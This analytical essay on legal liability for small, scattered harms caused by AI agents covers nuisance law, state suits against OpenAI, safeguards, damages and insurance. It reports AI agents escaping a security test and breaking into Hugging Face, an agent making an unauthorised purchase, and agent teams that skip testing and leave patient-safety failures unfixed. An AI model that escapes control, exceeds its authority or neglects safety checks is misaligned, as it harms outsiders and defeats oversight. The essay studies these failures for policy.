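The main American climate case concerns which law applies. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and Exxon Mobil over the local costs of climate change. The Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists claims including nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and breach of Colorado's consumer protection law.

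The companies say that federal environmental law and the federal government's power over foreign policy override these claims, and that no state can provide a remedy for pollution from outside its borders. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed in May 2025. Howe points out in *Supreme Court agrees to hear case on Colorado dispute over climate change* that the court expressed no view on whether Boulder should ultimately win. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and told the parties to address whether it has the power to hear the case at this stage.

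The justices heard argument on 5 October 2026, without Justice Alito. In *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*, Thakore and Kim (2026) report tough questions about the suit's future. The Court had not ruled by late October, and its decision may not come until mid-2027. In *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, Kusnetz (2026) writes that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. A four-to-four split would leave the Colorado decision in place without settling the question for other states.

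The outcome could affect suits over AI agents, since an agent in one state can disrupt services in another. If the Court relies on federal pollution statutes, the ruling would matter little for these suits, because Congress has passed nothing comparable for agents. A broad ruling that states can't regulate harm from outside their borders would matter much more. Even then, a state could reply that greenhouse gases from everywhere mix in the atmosphere, whereas a log can show that a particular developer's agent cancelled a booking in Denver.

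### Social media as a nuisance

American school districts have already brought public nuisance claims over digital products, suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube and alleging that addictive designs had harmed pupils' mental health and left schools to pay for the consequences. In June 2024 a Los Angeles judge dismissed such claims because the schools were suing over injuries to other people. In November 2024 a federal judge in Oakland let most of the districts' nuisance claims proceed. American courts disagree, but at least one has not required a nuisance to involve land or anything physical.

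State attorneys general have had more success. In August 2026 Meta settled with states over children's safety, for $16.7 billion according to *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) or $18 billion according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A settlement shows what a company will pay to avoid a judgment, but courts don't have to follow it in later cases. These cases also concern serious harm to individual children, so they are weak support for using nuisance law against millions of tiny losses.

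Critics think courts have stretched public nuisance too far. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It held that public nuisance did not cover the marketing of a lawful product, and noted that the company had sold only about 3% of the state's prescription opioids. It also said that a judge who orders one company to fund a state's response to addiction is making policy, which is the legislature's role. Thomas Merrill, in *Is Public Nuisance a Tort?* (2011), argues that public nuisance has always been a public action, closer to a prosecution than to a tort, and that legislatures should decide what it covers.

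Leslie Kendrick defends public nuisance law in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), arguing that it has always covered more than disputes about land and that public officials turn to it when other institutions have failed to deal with a widespread harm. Legislatures can restrict it, however. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that a state statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products, which ended a $650 million opioid judgment against pharmacies.

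The defenders have the better argument when a court orders something specific, such as removing lead paint, and the legislature can still object. The critics are more persuasive when a judge would have to supervise an industry for years, because judges hear only from the parties and have no technical staff. The *Boomer* majority gave the same reason for leaving air pollution to government.

### What the states want from OpenAI

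California's suit against OpenAI tests both arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The suit, filed on 16 November, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

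*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is similar to the butcher's defence in Maryland. It has some force as a complaint about fairness, but OpenAI's conduct wouldn't be safe just because other labs have the same problem.

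The complaint comes close to describing a scattered harm when it argues that people and organisations with internet-connected computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. An extra $2 of security spending by each of a million small businesses would be a harm of that kind. But the incidents in the complaint are break-ins at other organisations and at OpenAI itself, not small harms such as lost bookings or unwanted emails.

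Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October. The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Most of their examples are grave, such as encouraging suicide, but the complaints also mention poor tax advice. The states also raise rogue agents, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of them. West Virginia's complaint alleges "reckless deployment" of autonomous agents (News and Sentinel, *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children*, 2026).

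The October suits rest mainly on consumer protection law. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists statutes on consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and online design for children. Texas has also sued on consumer protection grounds, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. These laws can cover small losses among OpenAI's customers, because a state can seek a penalty for deception without proving what each customer lost. They are poorly suited to the stranger on the coach, who never read OpenAI's safety claims or bought anything from the company.

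The penalties could also be enormous. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. If a court counted each of the invented service's 12 million incidents as a violation, the basic penalty would be $120 billion for $24 million of harm. Arkansas also wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to stay away from self-improving models until it can show they will follow human values. Arkansas makes these requests under laws other than public nuisance, but critics of that doctrine could fairly say that the requests read like legislation.

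Florida sued in June, alleging product liability and citing mass shootings, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General can enforce both the state's consumer law and common law claims in the public interest, but a complaint about mass shootings is very different from one about lost coach seats. None of the state suits directly concerns small losses that agents impose on strangers. California's nuisance claim is the closest because it protects people who never dealt with OpenAI.

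### What a suit over common harm would need

A state that wanted to sue over an agent's common harm would first have to name a right that the public shares. The right to take part in a government consultation is a good candidate. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million. No single fake comment affected the outcome, but together they made it very hard for officials to tell what the public thought. AI agents could produce fake comments with less effort and make them more convincing.

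Trust in email from strangers is a weaker candidate for a public right. People have a right to use a public road, but not to be believed when they write to an author. A court might say that Sloan and other recipients have lost something valuable but not a right. The legislature would then have to create a rule, as Congress did for junk calls.

The state would also need to measure the total. New York's investigators could count fake comments because the agency had kept them all. With agent identifiers, the state could count messages or website requests by developer, much as regulators measure emissions from a chimney. The count need not be perfect, since the courts accepted a rough estimate in *Burlington Northern*. But without any count, judges and regulators couldn't tell whether an order had worked.

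A charge could then do much of what a lawsuit does. By the earlier estimate, an unwanted email wastes about 5.6 cents of the recipient's time. If the developer had to pay that much for each unsolicited message its agents sent, and passed the cost on, a user who told an agent to write to 500 people would pay $28. Many users would write to fewer people or drop the idea. The charge leaves out the loss of trust, which nobody can price with much confidence. To deal with this, a regulator could choose an acceptable total number of messages and raise the charge until the number sent falls to that level, as some environmental economists suggest for pollution. It would have to exempt messages that recipients had asked for and watch for agents that posed as people to avoid paying.

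Finally, somebody has to bring the case or collect the charge. Shavell's argument for regulation where victims won't sue is even stronger when there is no particular victim. But public authorities have limited budgets and tend to pursue harms that voters notice, and the state suits so far mostly concern children and cyberattacks. New York's investigation of the fake comments took about four years, and several marketing companies paid around $5 million in penalties. That was less than a dollar for each fake comment in the broadband campaign, and the repeal had taken effect long before then.

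## What would each regime lead a developer to build?

A penalty of less than a dollar per fake comment deters a company only if preventing each comment would have cost less than the penalty. Similarly, an AI developer that cares only about money will build a safeguard if it costs less than it is expected to save in legal bills.

### Seven safeguards for strangers

The safeguards that would help strangers most are fairly ordinary software features:

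- A rate limit caps how many requests or messages an agent can send in a given time. With one, the thousand agents at the clinic might not have crashed its website.
- An authorisation check makes the agent confirm that a booking or file belongs to its user before changing it. The hypothetical $3 million safeguard is of this kind.
- A do-not-contact list that covers all of a developer's agents would let Robin Sloan refuse their messages once, instead of once per sender.
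- An agent identifier tells the coach line, or the recipient of an email, whose agent it is dealing with.
- An action log lets someone trace a mistake afterwards.
- Reversible actions give people time to notice a mistake. An agent could hold a cancellation for ten minutes, or refuse to cancel anything it can't restore. Andrew's agent discovered that it couldn't restore the stranger's place only after removing it.
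- Monitoring of totals means counting small errors across all users. One wrongly cancelled seat looks like a glitch, but a million a month would be hard to miss.

Identifiers and logs mainly help victims find out who should pay, which is why a developer may prefer to do without them.

No safeguard works every time, so the invented example assumes that the safeguard stops only 80% of the harm. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's early agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases.

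### Which agent is supposed to check?

A safeguard can also fail because a service divides the work among several agents and none of them treats the overall result as its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. In each team, a manager agent split the job into eight parts, and eight programmer agents did one part each.

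With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

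The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but they explained the news task results much less well.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to name one programmer as safety lead with authority to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. It worked nearly as well in the news task, except with Opus 4.6.

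Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and a missed case of sepsis is far more serious than a lost coach seat. But a booking service that uses several agents could easily copy the remedy by making one of them responsible for effects on outsiders and letting it stop the others. The results also suggest a weakness in negligence law. A jury might well regard having agents review each other's work as good evidence of care, although the reviews achieved little in these tests. A developer that has to pay for the harm whether or not it took care has more reason to find out whether such reviews work.

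### The $2 example under each rule

The table applies several legal rules to the invented agent service, which causes 12 million incidents a year, each costing a different outsider $2. The safeguard costs $3 million a year and cuts both the number of incidents and the developer's payments by 80%. The developer is strictly liable and can afford to pay. The table includes the developer's own legal costs only in the row on individual suits, where 12 victims sue each year and each suit costs $5,000 to defend.

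| Legal rule | Developer pays without safeguard | Developer pays with safeguard | Safeguard saves | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 individual suits | $60,000 | $12,000 | $48,000 | No |
| Opt-in action, 0.6% of victims join | $144,000 | $28,800 | $115,200 | No |
| Class award, 4% claim, the rest goes back to the developer | $960,000 | $192,000 | $768,000 | No |
| Class settlement for 20% of the harm, nothing goes back | $4.8 million | $960,000 | $3.84 million | Yes |
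| Class award paid in full | $24 million | $4.8 million | $19.2 million | Yes |
| Public charge of $2 per incident | $24 million | $4.8 million | $19.2 million | Yes |
| Fixed damages of $500 per incident, everyone claims | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion | Yes |

Defending an individual suit accounts for nearly all of its cost, since damages add only $2. The developer would have to face 750 suits a year, or one for every 16,000 incidents, before the safeguard paid for itself. Even that rate is unlikely, because hardly anyone goes to court over $2.

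With a 4% claims rate, whether a class award leads the developer to build the safeguard depends on how the court pays the victims' lawyers. If they get a quarter of what victims claim, the developer owes another $240,000 and still leaves the safeguard out. If they get a quarter of the full $24 million, the developer owes another $6 million, and the safeguard is worth building because it saves about $5.6 million in total. The larger fee may therefore be the only part of the case that changes the developer's behaviour, even though it looks excessive beside the victims' $960,000.

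At $500 per incident, the developer builds the safeguard but still owes $1.2 billion for the remaining $4.8 million of harm. Spread over 1.2 billion tasks, that is $1 a task for less than half a cent of harm. If users won't pay an extra dollar to have an agent book a coach seat, the developer has to close a service that does much more good than harm. In practice, most victims wouldn't claim. If 4% of the money were claimed and the rest went back to the developer, it would owe $48 million, still ten times the harm.

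A public charge of $2 gives the developer the same incentive as a full class award, without lawyers or claim forms. The victims receive nothing, though, and the authority has to count the incidents and raise the charge to make up for any it misses.

If an injunction takes two years to win, the developer saves $6 million by delaying the safeguard, while strangers suffer $38.4 million in losses that it would have prevented.

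Mass arbitration is hard to put in the table because the result depends on fees, which came to $19 million for 10,000 claims in the earlier example. If the safeguard reduced the number of claims by 80%, it would save $15.2 million in fees. But the lawyers might still find 10,000 clients, in which case it would save nothing. If 30% of victims have accounts with the developer, 720,000 account holders would still lose $2 each year with the safeguard in place.

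The developer would do better by rewriting its terms of service to batch the claims, as OpenAI's terms did. That would cut the fees to $380,000 but would not prevent any seats from being cancelled.

### Careful agents that do too much

Strict liability and negligence can lead a developer to build the same safeguard but still result in different amounts of harm. If the court treats the safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that builds it owes nothing in negligence for the 2.4 million incidents that remain. Under strict liability, the developer owes $4.8 million for those incidents, so it also has a reason to cut back on the tasks that cause them.

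Suppose half of this remaining harm comes from 12 million tasks on fully booked services, which is 20 cents of harm per task, and the developer earns 5 cents on each. Under strict liability, the developer would drop these tasks or raise the price to cover the harm, leaving only the customers willing to pay it. Under negligence, it would keep offering the tasks at the same price.

Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law has a fundamental limit, because courts ask whether a defendant took reasonable precautions, not whether it should have engaged in the activity at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model that nobody can make safe may itself be negligent, just as courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

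This reply is convincing for a model that steals or encourages suicide, but less so for small harms. Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury blame a driver for choosing a longer, prettier route to the shops, even though the extra distance puts pedestrians at risk. One more booking by a reasonably careful agent seems closer to the longer drive than to the harmful drug.

### When the user or the deployer pays

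If users had to pay for the agent's mistakes, their best option would be to choose a safer agent, because they can't change the software and approving every task costs more than the mistakes do. Users who knew that the safeguard costs less than the harm it prevents would pay for it, and the developer would build it to win their business. But users would have to know each agent's error rate and expect victims to collect compensation. If only one victim in a hundred does, the safeguard would save the user less than 0.02 cents a task and cost 0.25 cents.

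Deployers are better placed to bargain. Suppose the ten equal companies that share one developer's model must each pay for the harm their assistants do. The safeguard is too expensive for any of them to build alone, but it would save each of them $1.92 million a year. Each would therefore pay the developer an extra $500,000 for a model that included it, and the developer would collect $5 million for a $3 million feature. Deployer liability can thus produce the same safeguard as developer liability, as long as deployers can compare models and can afford to pay the claims.

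The policy researcher Dean Ball suggests a more ambitious use of contracts in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent, with terms that reflect the risk and provide for compensating bystanders. Developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims. A reader commented that the harder question concerns an injured person who has no contract with the developer. This is a good objection, because unless the law sets minimum terms, the developer and its customer have little reason to promise money to a stranger who can no longer sue either of them.

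### Owing more than the company has

A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of liability beyond that amount may not change its behavior. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer release, because extra care might persuade a jury that it owes nothing.

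Fixed damages can bankrupt a developer even when compensation for actual losses of $2 per victim seldom would. Suppose the agent service's developer is worth $500 million and expects every victim to collect $500, however careful it was. It would owe $6 billion without the safeguard and $1.2 billion with it. Since it can't pay either sum, it gains nothing by spending $3 million on the safeguard. At $10 per incident, it would owe $120 million without the safeguard and $24 million with it. It could pay either sum, so building the safeguard would cut its liability by $96 million. A defence for careful companies, like the one for do-not-call claims, would also restore the incentive to build the safeguard at $500 per incident.

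Small deployers have the same problem at much lower sums. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank can deploy an agent to thousands of users. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that a company's resources limit what tort law can deter. Partly for this reason, they would use tort law to supplement safety regulation, not replace it.

### Insurers are backing away

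Lawmakers often require insurance when defendants may be unable to pay, as they do for car drivers. Insurance can also preserve the incentive to take care. An insurer that knew the agent service's record would charge a little over $24 million a year without the safeguard and a little over $4.8 million with it. But this works only if the insurer can check the safeguard and is willing to offer coverage.

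Many insurers seem not to want to cover harm from AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that remove cover for harm from generative AI. Depending on the clause, they exclude bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", a category that typically includes defamation. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies. Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy probably wouldn't have covered a stranger's $2 rebooking fee, because the fee doesn't fall into any of these categories.

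Insurers have good reason to fear one fault that causes thousands of claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If the deployers all run the same model and one bad update would affect them all, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and then $1 billion at once. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

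It also has little past experience to work from. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI barely appear.

Some insurers are adapting instead of leaving. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes changes to cover for hacking. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. This could work well for small harms, because a company that monitors every action can count errors that nobody reports. But an insurer saves money only by preventing losses it would otherwise pay for, so if strangers never claim their $2, Harbor has no more financial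 reason to protect them than the developer has.

### The advantage of not knowing

Suppose victims can trace every incident to the developer if it keeps logs, but only 1% of them if it doesn't. Without logs, the developer pays $240,000 a year and leaves the safeguard out. With logs, its cheapest option is to build the safeguard and pay $4.8 million in damages, for a total of $7.8 million a year plus the cost of the logs. Keeping no records saves it more than $7.5 million a year. Raising the damages would strengthen the incentive not to keep logs, unless the law also required them or made a company without them bear the burden of proof.

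The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, while one that publishes the model for anyone to download usually can't. Victims of a downloaded model will find it harder to prove which model hurt them, so the causation rule can reward the riskier kind of release. He thinks negligence, unlike strict liability, offsets this a little, because a jury may consider the riskier release careless.

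Monitoring totals carries a similar risk, because the developer's own count could prove that it knew about the errors and so lead to punitive damages. A legislature could reduce this risk by barring punitive damages for errors that a company promptly counts, reports and corrects, while leaving it liable for actual losses.

### Protection in exchange for an audit

Ball (2025) would go further and give audited developers a safe harbour, meaning protection from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could volunteer for an annual audit, and those that passed would be protected unless they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

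Ball makes a serious case against relying on liability. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. If someone uses a telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company, because the range of possible misuse is too wide for any provider to pay for. He also worries that plaintiffs will sue the richest company involved and not the most blameworthy one. Anthropic was wrongly blamed for the AI Village emails, which suggests that this worry is realistic. And Ball fears that a single bad ruling by a judge or jury without technical expertise could set the American industry back by much more than a month. Damages of $1.2 billion for $4.8 million of harm would be a good example.

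The telephone comparison is weaker when an agent makes the mistake, because a booking assistant, unlike a phone, may choose to cancel a stranger's seat. Ball largely accepts this distinction. He thinks OpenAI could and probably should be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people, and his safe harbour covers only misuse by others.

It could still be hard to say which small harms count as misuse. A user who tells an agent to email 500 writers is arguably misusing it, which would protect the developer. In the gym case, the answer might depend on the disputed order of events.

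Ball also argues that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the American scheme for vaccine injuries. That is a strong objection to tort law as a way of compensating people, but it matters less for deterrence, because the developer pays the whole sum whoever receives it. Once the agent service has its safeguard, a full award is $4.8 million a year, of which $2.4 million would go to lawyers and administration. The safeguard's net benefit of $16.2 million is far larger than that $2.4 million, so the system would be worth running despite the waste.

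What the audit covers matters at least as much as the immunity. A developer that can't be sued will build the $3 million safeguard only if the auditor requires it, and an auditor concerned with cyberattacks and bioweapons may never ask about coach seats. Ball designed his scheme mainly for the gravest harms, but he says that if an audit were extended to cover bias, the legal protection should grow to match. Likewise, a company should keep its ordinary liability for any harm the auditor hasn't examined.

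Lawmakers have been more willing to adopt audits than immunity. An early version of a California bill would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill stalled that year and that its backers planned to change the legal protection. One backer was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. The governor approved a new version, the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026), on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes it as a framework for independent bodies to assess AI systems, and reports that a second law creates a register of auditors. CIO Dive's description of SB 813 mentions no protection from lawsuits.

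In July 2026, Illinois made annual independent audits compulsory for large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would give developers conditional immunity for their products' errors, potentially a much broader protection than Ball's protection against misuse.

Haykel discusses another replacement for lawsuits, a fund that pays victims regardless of fault. Its effect on safeguards would depend on how developers' contributions are set. If every developer contributed the same amount, none would save money by being careful. If each paid $2 for every incident its agents caused, the fund would work like the public charge, except that the victims would get the money.

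### Have lawsuits changed AI products?

There is little direct evidence of how liability rules affect what developers build. In most of the incidents Haykel collects, the company changed its product after bad publicity, without a lawsuit. Amazon updated Alexa in 2021 after the assistant suggested that a child touch a penny to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. A Chevrolet dealer disabled its chatbot in 2023 after a user got it to agree to sell a $70,000 vehicle for $1. In 2025, after a customer service bot for the coding tool Cursor invented a rule that drove customers away, the company paid refunds and promised to label AI replies. The AI Village likewise told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email after well-known programmers complained.

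Haykel's list includes one successful small claim. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Haykel does not mention any change to the chatbot.

AI companies have changed their products after some lawsuits over much graver harms. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued the company in August 2025. In November of that year Character.AI, which also faced suits over young users' deaths, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but both companies were also under pressure from journalists, politicians and regulators, so nobody can say how much the suits contributed.

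Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that lawsuits deter companies more by damaging their reputations than by making them pay. He also cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls, because plaintiffs' lawyers investigated the designs. If AI litigation works the same way, the documents that a class action uncovers about an agent's error rate could do more to change the developer's behavior than a modest award. The effect would probably be weaker for cancelled seats than for dangerous cars, since newspapers have less reason to report losses of $2 each, even when a million people suffer them.
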